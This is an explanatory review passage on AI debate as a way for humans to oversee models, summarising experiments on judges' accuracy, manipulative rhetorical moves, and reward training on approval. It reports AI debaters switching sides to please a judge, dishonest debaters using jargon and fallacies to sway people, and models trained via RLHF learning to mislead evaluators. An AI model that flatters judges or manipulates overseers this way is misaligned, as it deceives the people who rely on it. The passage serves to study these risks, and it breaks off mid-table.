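Appeals to false intuitions misled some of Michael and colleagues' judges, even though those judges began with almost no opinion about the QuALITY questions. People often have much firmer opinions about vaccines or climate change. Two studies recorded what judges believed before a debate and checked whether they changed their minds.

### COVID-19 claims before mainstream and sceptical judges

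In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Judges had to say whether a claim was true or false. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the outlook for hospital patients, and another was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

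To find judges with clear views, the researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States about the origin of the virus, the safety and effectiveness of vaccines, and how well masks protect people. They chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. Judges could ask questions between rounds. The models could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the wrong answer. Judges had to rely on the models' account of those pages, so a citation was much weaker evidence than a verified quote from a story.

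| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds results from human judges on climate change claims and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

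On COVID-19, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the sceptics' result was not significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, so the gap came from how they responded to a single adviser. The published results imply that mainstream judges ended up agreeing with 71% of the advisers who defended a wrong answer, while sceptics agreed with 53%. Both groups agreed with more than 80% of the advisers who defended a correct one. Sceptics may have been warier of the adviser, but the evidence for any difference between the groups is thin. A test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's views was not significant (p = 0.13).

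The sceptics' first answers were also almost as accurate as the mainstream judges'. For example, someone who thinks masks are useless will readily accept the true claim that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones, while someone who trusts masks may reject it. A judge's general outlook was therefore a poor predictor of whether they started with the wrong answer on a given claim.

Judges' confidence in their wrong answers seems to have mattered more. After a debate, judges corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence (up to 40 on a scale of 100), 50% of those held with moderate confidence, and 33.3% of those held with high confidence (above 70).

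Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies. Judges were still overconfident after debates, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

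One serious weakness of the comparison is that the judges in the debates were more practised and probably more careful than those in the consultancies. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges' first answers were only slightly more accurate, so they probably did not know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

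### How the models tried to persuade these judges

Rahman and colleagues also looked at which persuasion strategies the models used. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate how strongly each strategy featured, using a list from research on AI conversations about conspiracy theories. The table gives the share of claims on which both models detected a strategy. A range means that the figures for sceptical and mainstream judges differed.

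| Strategy | Debates | Advisers defending a correct answer | Advisers defending a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing conflicting evidence | 67% | 52–56% | 43–48% |
| Urging critical thinking | 25–28% | 15% | 20–23% |
| Offering another explanation | 23–27% | 25–29% | 30–35% |
| Pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies | 7–8% | 0–3% | 1–2% |
| Warning of harm | 3–5% | 3–5% | 6–10% |

The models rarely told stories, built rapport or appealed to empathy. Advisers defending a wrong answer cited conflicting evidence less often than those defending a correct one, and more often urged the judge to think critically or offered another explanation. This makes sense, since someone with less evidence can still raise doubts about the other side's evidence.

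However, the analysis did not compare the strategies in winning and losing arguments, so these figures show only which strategies the models used. The models were also prompted to support their case with cited sources, which partly explains why evidence dominates. A model trained to win verdicts might use a different mix of strategies.

### Ten topics that few people know well

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people have weaker opinions. Their judges first picked one of two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then picked between two narrower statements and said how confident they were. One such pair was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The correct statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The wrong one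 was that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because the idea was not viable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the narrower statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In the debate on supersonic policy, the honest debater said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that American regulators had banned civil supersonic flight in 1973 because of sonic booms. The dishonest debater argued that the research had failed, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This sounds decisive only to a judge who already holds the false belief that no such aircraft ever flew, and is obviously wrong to one who remembers Concorde.

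The rules required this kind of argument. Each debater had to reason from the general statement that matched its answer, so the dishonest debater could not admit that Concorde flew and lie only about the policy. A debater allowed to do that would have been harder to catch. Debaters also did not know what the judge believed. For these reasons, Carro and colleagues say their results describe average debates rather than the worst an adversary could do.

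The researchers wanted about half of the judges in each condition to hold the correct general belief, so that debate had as many chances to correct a wrong belief as to undermine a right one. The replies were already fairly even, and where they were not, a program randomly removed some from the larger group. The final split was nearly even in debate (47 judges with the correct belief and 45 with the wrong one) but less so in consultancy (48 and 32).

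The experiments had 507 participants, but the main debate result comes from the 92 who each read one debate and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy did not meaningfully change (51.3% to 48.8%). Consultancy still raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

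The debate group happened to start 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was about 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, but the groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −6 to 24 points. The evidence that debate improved on judges' first answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them more accurate than consultancy would have.

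Even after the debate, 42% of verdicts were wrong. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with the correct general belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the wrong one, though neither change was statistically significant on its own. The second group improved more but remained below the 50% expected from guessing.

High confidence protected only moderately against error. Carro and colleagues pooled these judges with others who had read debates before a group discussion. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but discarded 72% of the verdicts. A similar filter had worked much better in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

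Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about American policy, for instance, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as when the question didn't change, but not significantly better than guessing. Judges may have revised their general belief as well as their answer to one question, but the sample is too small to show this.

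Another weakness is that no specialists checked the statements, which Carro and colleagues wrote themselves. The United States funded a supersonic airliner until 1971, so the "wrong" answer about its policy is partly true. A judge who knew this history could have chosen that answer for a good reason.

### Debate mostly protected correct answers

Average accuracy hides two different effects, because a debate can correct a judge who was wrong and mislead one who was right. The results of both studies allow a count of each:

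| Study and protocol | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Unfamiliar topics, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Unfamiliar topics, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both studies, debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did. Debate did better because it misled fewer of the judges who had started with the right answer.

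Judges who started with the wrong answer could still be corrected. In the COVID-19 consultancies, they switched 75% of the time when an adviser argued for the correct answer. In debates, where a dishonest debater defended their original answer, they switched only 45% of the time. Judges who started with the correct answer were also less likely to switch in debates. A lone adviser arguing for a wrong answer changed their minds 51% of the time, compared with 15% in debates, where an opponent defended the correct answer.

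An opponent therefore makes judges less likely to change their minds in either direction, but it prevents more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The drawback is that a judge who begins with a false belief will always hear someone defend it. Of the 39 wrong verdicts after debates on unfamiliar topics, 35 came from judges who had been wrong from the start. On COVID-19, the figure was 91 of 134. In these studies, the dishonest debater succeeded mainly by keeping judges in an error they had already made, which requires less persuasion than creating a new one.

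The two studies cannot show which arguments, if any, kept judges at their first answer. Some judges may have paid little attention to the debate, and others may have found both sides equally convincing and stayed with the answer they had. Finding out would require varying the arguments while holding the judges' initial beliefs fixed.

### Votes and discussions among several judges

Combining the verdicts of judges who hold different beliefs might cancel some of their errors. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. They arranged the groups so that most members held the correct general belief in half of them and the wrong one in the other half. The members never met, so the researchers worked out how each group would have voted before and after the debate.

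Simple majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence, so that one judge who is 95% confident can outvote two who are 40% confident, raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both improvements were significant (p = 0.028), but the two methods differed by only two groups out of 72.

The gain from voting was also modest. In the three experiments that supplied these judges, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. If three judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). For p = 0.59, this is about 63%, very close to the actual result.

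The same formula shows that voting fails when p is below one half. The majority is then right less often than its individual members, because voting reinforces the error they share, and a larger jury drawn from the same misinformed public would not fix this. Groups in which most members started with the wrong general belief were right only 41.7% of the time after a simple vote and 44.4% after a weighted one.

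Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy either. In another experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate, answered on their own and then discussed it in an online chat for three to ten minutes, while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A developer who used confidence to decide which verdicts to trust would therefore have trusted these judges more after the discussion, even though they were no more accurate.

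In another version, each person chatted with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant, and confidence again rose by five points.

### Panels of model judges

Carro and colleagues also ran discussions among AI judges, using prompts to control what each judge was told to believe. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. Some copies were given the correct general belief and the others the wrong one, and one group always outnumbered the other by one judge. After reading a debate, the judges exchanged arguments and answered again.

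The table shows how often a judge with the minority's belief switched sides during the discussion.

| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Wrong minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, 7 judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse, 3 judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, 7 judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones, even though the correct minorities had been more confident before the discussion. Debate is premised on the truth being easier to defend, which predicts the opposite. But the gap was not statistically significant, and it might come from the prompts, if copies told to hold the wrong belief followed that instruction more rigidly.

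In diverse panels, which mixed five different models, judges in a wrong minority gave way more often than in uniform panels. The difference was significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in diverse panels of seven, while in uniform panels of seven it fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. The diverse judges also had different invented backgrounds, such as religion and political affiliation, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or of backgrounds helped. The result gives some support to using diverse juries as a defence against judge hacking, which researchers have proposed on theoretical grounds.

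Requiring uniform panels of three to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority then switched 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority.

These results may be weak evidence about groups of people. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged alone after being told to hold the wrong general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. Among people who really held the wrong belief, debate raised accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4%. Other models told to hold the wrong belief improved with debate, but the largest gain, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, was only from 3.5% to 20.2%.

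### Debaters who choose the side the judge prefers

In all of these debates, the experimenters assigned the two sides, which ensured that someone argued against the judge's belief. The 2018 rules let debaters choose their own answers, and a debater rewarded for winning may prefer the answer the judge already favors.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested four models on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no agreed right answer. They first asked the models for their own views several times in different words, and kept only questions on which every model was consistent. Then they described a judge likely to disagree with the model, told the model it had to persuade that judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that put professional duty above retribution might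 face a judge described as vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice.

When the prompt described the judge as favoring a different view, the models often abandoned their own view for the judge's. They switched far less often when the prompt did not describe the judge (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as lone advisers, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent.

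The switch did not necessarily help them win. The actual judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to stay objective and not to play the person described. With that judge, all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. The experiment therefore shows that models will try to please a judge, but not that people reward them for it.

If people do reward this habit, training could strengthen it. Two debaters who both choose the judge's preferred answer would leave a false belief unchallenged, as could a lone adviser in open consultancy. Letting debaters know what the judge believes seems less dangerous when their sides are fixed. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments with AI judges imitating the human participants, accuracy after debate was 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's background and beliefs, and 77.3% when they did not.

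## Debates rewritten with anchoring, jargon, fallacies and extra length (2026)

Michael et al. and Khan et al. looked for misleading moves by rereading debates that had ended in wrong verdicts. This suggests which moves might matter, but it cannot show that a move caused a verdict. In October 2026, Liu et al. published an experiment that can show this. They rewrote one side of AI-written debates to include a particular move, then compared the verdicts of people who had read different versions. They preregistered the study, recording their main hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data.

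### Four detective stories and 68 debates

The debates are about four short detective stories with published solutions. In *The Diamond Necklace*, a hostess leaves a necklace on her bed during a dinner party and later finds it gone. The honest debater accuses Fiona Duncan, the guest who stole it, and the dishonest debater accuses Colonel Barrow, the innocent guest whom readers on a puzzle website had suspected most.

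The judges read only the debate, which had six turns. Each side described the case using facts that suited it, then made its accusation, then rebutted the other side's. Debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any.

Each story had one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones, with two versions of each of the four moves for each side. The researchers rewrote only the accusation and rebuttal of the side using the move. Applying every move to both the honest and the dishonest side let them measure persuasion separately from truth.

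They recruited 400 people online, who each judged one debate and earned a $0.50 bonus for a correct verdict. They excluded two people who could not say what the story was about and 29 who read faster than 400 words a minute, a limit that was not in the preregistered plan. Of the 369 who remained, 72 had read an unaltered debate and 297 an altered one.

### The four moves

| Move | What the debater does | Example based on the paper's appendix |
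|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Makes one early point the standard for judging everything later | A team missed its first deadline, so its later improvements count only if they outweigh that |
| Jargon | Restates ordinary facts in technical or legal terms | A witness's mistake about the time becomes a "localized temporal inconsistency" |
| Fallacy | Relies on one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning | Either the witness is right in every detail or the witness invented the whole encounter |
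| Extra length | Adds a second reason with its own facts | Muddy footprints link Daniel to the garden, and someone also saw him near a gate with a broken latch |

The fallacy in the example is a false dilemma, because the witness could be partly right. The other six fallacies include the straw man (attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim) and the hasty generalization (drawing a broad conclusion from very little evidence).

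Jargon and fallacies give a judge no good reason to change a verdict. Anchoring and extra length are less clearly misleading. Psychologists often study anchoring with a starting value that should not matter. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) describes court judges whose damage awards were influenced by an absurd settlement demand of $10 million. In these debates, however, the anchor was a real clue that the debater kept returning to, as any debater with a strong clue might.

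The longer arguments contained more evidence as well as more words, and a judge may reasonably find two reasons stronger than one. One judge who read the longer case against Colonel Barrow called it more persuasive because it mentioned his baggy suit with large pockets. The researchers' plan for this story lists the pockets as the additional reason against him, so this judge may have responded to the added fact rather than the length.

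### A shift of 8.6 points

Call the side that speaks first A and the other side B. Liu and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which predicts the probability p that a judge picks A:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βX

X is +1 if A uses a move, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. The constant α measures how far judges lean towards A in general, and β measures how far a move shifts them towards the side using it. The fitted values were 0.448 for α and 0.366 for β.

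With these values, 69.3% of judges pick A when A uses a move and 52.0% pick A when B does. The average shift towards the manipulated side is half of this gap, reported as 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

Differences between the stories cannot explain this shift, because every story had as many debates with A manipulated as with B manipulated. The p-value was calculated as if all 369 verdicts were independent, but about five judges read each altered debate and the debates all came from four stories. The shift could be larger or smaller with other stories.

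The model also assumes that a move helps both sides equally, which the verdicts do not clearly support:

| Debate | Judges | Picked A | Picked A, according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| A uses a move | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| B uses a move | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

When B used a move, its share of the verdicts rose from 29% to 50%. When A used one, its share fell from 71% to 67%. That fall could easily be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that the moves helped A, which spoke first. A was already winning most of the unaltered debates, so it may have had less to gain.

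The moves did not make the judges less accurate overall, because a move that helped the dishonest side in one debate helped the honest side in another. Judges were right in 51% of both the altered and the unaltered debates, as calculated from the published counts. Such moves would reduce accuracy if dishonest debaters used them more often or more effectively than honest ones.

An accuracy of 51% is about chance, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges were right after 88% of debates. People may be easier to sway with things other than evidence when they can't tell which side's evidence is better, so the shift might be smaller in debates where verified quotes settle more of the questions.

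### Why the moves cannot be ranked

| Move | Judges | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 |
| Fallacy | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 |

None of the four moves had a significant effect by itself, even before the researchers corrected for testing four at once. The moves' effects also did not differ significantly from one another (p = .956). The estimated effect of extra length was in the same direction as the 2022 correlation between longer arguments and winning, but it does not confirm that length alone persuades people.

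The experiment was too small to study the moves separately. A study would need about 250 judges per move to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 8.6 points, and this one had about 75. Reliably detecting the four-point difference between length and fallacies would take more than 2,000 judges for each.

### Screened debates and opponents who could not reply

Before recruiting people, the researchers showed each altered debate to six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6-point shift therefore comes from manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and typical jargon might have a smaller effect.

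Measured the same way, the models' own verdicts shifted by about 25 points, though the researchers had chosen these debates because the models' verdicts shifted. In the story of a stolen school trophy, five of the six models picked the right suspect in the unaltered debate, but all six picked the wrong one after one of the jargon rewrites.

This screening was milder than training on human verdicts, which could let a debater try many more variations and learn from people's reactions. Liu and colleagues told their models which moves to use, so the experiment does not show whether a model would learn them.

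The opponent's turns were written for the original argument and stayed the same in every version. Liu and colleagues write that presentation can sway judges even when the other side has an opportunity to respond, but these debates did not allow a reply to the altered argument. The experiment shows that judges often fail to resist these tactics without the opponent's help. A debater whose position had been distorted might have reduced the effect by replying "that is not what I said."

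Unlike Carro and colleagues, the researchers did not ask anyone for a verdict without a debate, so the study cannot show whether the debates helped.

### Did it matter who spoke first?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the honest debater spoke second (p < .001). The gap was wider in the unaltered debates, at 75% against 32%. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial order effect and say they balanced the speaking order to avoid confounding.

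The study balanced speaking order across the four stories, but not within them. The honest debater always spoke first in *The Diamond Necklace* and a story about a missing quarterback, and always spoke second in the stories about a missing briefcase and the school trophy. The results would look the same if the first two stories were easier. Even if order made no difference, randomly choosing two of the four stories would pick the two easiest one time in six, so the evidence for an order effect is far weaker than the p-value suggests.

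The briefcase story is hard to judge. A famous burglar is posing as one of a train's porters, and the solution clears one porter partly because a sophisticated criminal would not forget a passenger's name. A judge could reasonably find that reasoning unconvincing.

Readers vote on these mysteries on a website, and their votes give a rough check on how hard the mysteries are. The table compares those votes with the verdicts of the debate judges who explained their decisions. The readers' column counts only guilty votes for the two suspects in the debate.

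| Story | First speaker | Readers' votes for the culprit | Debate judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | Honest | 84% | 72% |
| Diamond necklace | Honest | 53% | 66% |
| Missing briefcase | Dishonest | 58% | 29% |
| School trophy | Dishonest | 86% | 51% |

In the stories where the honest debater spoke second, the judges did about 30 points worse than the readers. In the other two stories, the judges did about as well as the readers on average, so the difficulty of the stories probably doesn't explain the whole gap. However, the readers had the full text and more suspects to choose from, and the debates may have presented the evidence in the last two stories badly.

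AI judges, by contrast, seem to favor the second speaker. In the unaltered debates, the six models picked the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts. Carro and colleagues also found, in a 2025 experiment on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, that the model judge significantly favored the second speaker when debaters took turns. The second speaker can answer the first in every round and gives the last speech, which nobody can answer. Most earlier studies avoided this advantage by having both sides write at the same time.

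*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses the last speaker's advantage in a simplified mathematical model. In this model, a debate's error is at least half the largest advantage a debater can gain by speaking last. The paper therefore suggests testing a debate by reversing the speaking order and measuring how much the debaters' rewards change. If they change a lot, the debate is probably not leading judges to the truth.

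This test requires running the same debate in both orders, as *When Order Matters* (2026) does for discussions among AI models, keeping the models, questions and rules the same. Reversing the order usually changes what the debaters say, because each responds to the earlier speeches. But in the detective-story debates, the debaters worked from fixed outlines rather than each other's exact words, so the researchers could probably have swapped the speeches with little rewriting.

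### Judges rarely noticed the moves

After giving a verdict, each judge answered questions about biased behavior in the debate, which the questionnaire defined as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence the decision. Of the judges who had read an altered debate, 55% said they had noticed biased behavior, compared with 49% of those who had read an unaltered one, so most of these reports are weak evidence that judges noticed the alterations.

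Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% identified the technique used. Extra length was the easiest to recognize, at 21%, compared with about 8% for each of the other techniques.

Judges who correctly named the manipulated side had picked it as the winner 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = .014). Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing the manipulation may lead people to discount the argument. But judges were asked about bias after they had chosen a winner, so they may instead have been more willing to call the side they rejected biased. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask judges about bias before the verdict or warn some of them in advance.

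Noticing which side had been manipulated did not make judges more accurate either. Judges who named that side chose the correct answer 52% of the time, and the others 51%. This is to be expected when half of the manipulations support the correct answer, because a judge who distrusts an argument for its style will sometimes reject a correct one.

Judges who said they knew the technique used in their debate were just as likely to side with the debater using it as judges who didn't. Judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of having picked the debater using the technique (p = .048), though this was one of many comparisons and could be a chance result.

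### What judges said about physical evidence

Liu and colleagues also sorted 242 written explanations by the main reason each judge gave. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The researchers suggest that directing judges towards certain kinds of evidence might help them, but note that the association does not prove this.

The results for each story make the suggestion less promising. Only three of the 56 judges who cited physical evidence had read about the briefcase or the trophy. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence were right less often than those who didn't (63% against 76%). The advantage came from *The Diamond Necklace*, where 85% of those who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the rest.

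In that story, the physical clue was the marks Fiona's high heels left in the carpet. A judge who cites the marks to explain a verdict has usually already picked Fiona, so citing them is correlated with answering correctly. In another story, the physical evidence might point to an innocent person.

Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from these tactics either. Judges who relied on it chose the manipulated side in 31 of 45 altered debates (69%). Those who relied on contradictions in the story chose the manipulated side in only two of eight, but eight debates are too few to support a conclusion.

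### Checklists and scoring rubrics

Liu and colleagues propose that judges use a checklist or a scoring rubric like those in debating competitions to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counter-arguments before they decide, but they did not test this. They write that checklists and similar aids have reduced variation between court judges' decisions, and cite *Blinking on the Bench* on such aids. That paper recommends checklists for court judges but does not report a trial of them. Its evidence comes from medicine, where a computer system that reminded doctors of possible diagnoses reduced unsafe diagnostic plans from 45.2% to 32.7%.

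The paper does report experiments suggesting that detailed rules help judges resist bias. In one, court judges read about a case, learned how an appeal had ended and said which outcome had been most likely. Of those told that the appeal court had upheld the decision, 81.5% chose that outcome, compared with 40.4% and 27.8% of those told of other outcomes. In the other experiment, judges decided whether the police had sufficient grounds to search a car, a question governed by detailed legal rules. They found the grounds sufficient in 27.7% of cases when they knew that the search had uncovered drugs and a murder weapon, and in 23.9% when they did not, a difference that was not significant.

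The rules may have made the judges think more carefully, but the two tasks also differed in other ways. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich also warn that judges can apply checklists mechanically or consider only a few of the factors.

Research on AI judges suggests that the benefit of a checklist depends on which checks it includes. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), models graded written reports. Without a checklist, one model accepted every report that omitted a finding, because it had no instruction to check for completeness. Grading with a handwritten list of six checks caught every flaw and passed at least 95.8% of the correct reports. Grading with a model-generated list rejected nearly all of the correct reports.

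Judges can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a way to clarify the wording of AI judges' rubrics. On one of three datasets, the judges agreed with each other more often afterwards, but their agreement with human raters did not improve.

The detective-story experiment shows how a rubric can miss a fallacy. A model scored both sides of every debate on six criteria, each worth up to five points. The researchers kept only debates in which both sides scored at least 27 out of 30. One criterion covered logic, yet arguments deliberately built on fallacies passed. A side could score 2 out of 5 for argumentation and still reach 27 with full marks for clarity, organization, evidence, responsiveness and conduct. A rubric for debate judges would probably need to treat a serious error in reasoning as a reason to reject the argument,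 rather than let good style make up for it.

In the closest test with human participants, people evaluated AI answers rather than debates. Recchia and colleagues had two groups check long answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and gave one group structured guidance, also written by GPT-4, on how to do the research. The guidance produced no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

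In another of their experiments, some participants read arguments for both possible answers before chatting with the model. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, though not overall. Debate already gives judges both sides, so a checklist would have to add something else.

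## What happens when human approval becomes the training reward

The models in the detective-story experiment used jargon and fallacies because they were instructed to. Liu and colleagues warn that training models on judges' verdicts could teach them to use such tactics without instructions, since this training may reward whatever sways judges.

### How verdicts become a reward

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, and training needs a score for a very large number of arguments, so a reward model stands in for the judges. In debate, this would take four steps:

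1. People judge a set of debates. Each record contains the transcript and the side the judge picked.
2. Developers fit the reward model to these records. It gives each side's arguments a score s and predicts that side A wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). Fitting adjusts the scores until the predictions match the verdicts as closely as possible.
3. The debater model writes new arguments and the reward model scores them. No person reads them.
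4. A learning algorithm changes the debater so that high-scoring arguments become more probable. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat many times.

None of these steps uses the correct answer. Suppose the records include 1,000 debates in which both sides have equally good evidence but only one side uses jargon, and judges pick that side 587 times. The predictions fit best if jargon adds ln(587/413), or about 0.35, to a side's score. Strong evidence also adds to the score, and the records do not show whether jargon or evidence is a good reason to pick a side.

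Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Under a common form of this limit, the optimal result multiplies the original probability of each argument by e^(r/β) and rescales the total to 1, where r is the argument's reward and a smaller β means a looser limit. If the limit is loose, a small advantage with judges can turn an occasional habit into the debater's normal style. Suppose the original debater uses jargon in 10% of its arguments, the reward is the chance of winning, and jargon raises that chance from 50% to 58.7%. Training then raises its use of jargon to about 21% with a β of 0.1, and to about 90% with a β of 0.02.

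Debaters still have an incentive to use jargon after their opponents start using it. Against an equally matched opponent who uses jargon, a debater wins 50% of the time with it and 41% without it.

### When a persuasive move lowers accuracy

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose the honest side wins 60% of debates, or log-odds of about 0.41. A move adds 0.35 to the log-odds of whichever side uses it, roughly the effect behind the 8.6-point shift Liu and colleagues measured. The last column assumes the move also halves the weight judges give to the evidence, whichever side uses it.

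| Who uses the move | Honest side wins | Honest side wins if the move also halves the weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 60% | 60% |
| Only the honest side | 68% | 64% |
| Only the dishonest side | 51% | 46% |
| Both sides | 60% | 55% |

In both columns, each side wins more often by using the move, whatever the other side does, so training would push both sides towards it. If the move helps them equally and judges still give the evidence full weight, accuracy returns to 60%, though the debates may become more tiresome to read.

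A persuasive tactic does lasting harm if it helps dishonest debaters more than honest ones, or if it makes judges pay less attention to the evidence. Either side can use jargon, but a quotation cut short to reverse its meaning mainly helps the side that the full text contradicts. A model that learns both tactics and argues both sides would probably use jargon in every debate, but use misleading quotations only when defending wrong answers.

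A move can also displace evidence by taking up space. Khan and colleagues' debaters had 150 words per argument, so 50 words of legal terminology would leave only 100 for quotations and explanation. If judges start out right 88% of the time and both sides use a move that halves the weight of the evidence, accuracy falls to about 73%.

Nobody has measured how much these moves reduce the influence of evidence on judges. Liu and colleagues altered only one side of each debate. Even when neither side was altered, their judges were right only about half the time, so the evidence had little visible influence for the moves to reduce.

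Lower judge accuracy also weakens a debater's incentive to choose the correct answer when it is free to pick a side. If the honest side wins 60% of debates, defending the correct answer wins 20 percentage points more often than defending the wrong one, but if the honest side wins only 51.4%, the gap is less than three points.

### Training on approval made wrong answers more convincing (2024)

In the closest experiment with people, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to get single answers accepted rather than to win debates. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time accepts it, and how it scores on the automatic measure used in training. A model may learn to get high automatic scores with output that people would reject at a glance, such as a barely readable summary, and developers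 can then see that something has gone wrong. Wen and colleagues tested for a more dangerous result, in which people accept the wrong answers too.

In their reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for it. They started with Llama-2-7B, a small language model, and taught it to imitate the answers and arguments that people had written for Michael and colleagues' experiment. They then trained two versions of it with reinforcement learning. The reward model for one version was based on human judgments from Khan and colleagues' study, and the reward model for the other was based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one.

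For the second task, programming, Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This score correlated with human judgments at 0.59, nearly as well as people's judgments correlated with one another (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

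Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the reading answers. They could search the passage but had only three minutes for each question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions, from both before and after training. Neither group knew which model had written an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

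| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments from Khan and colleagues | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
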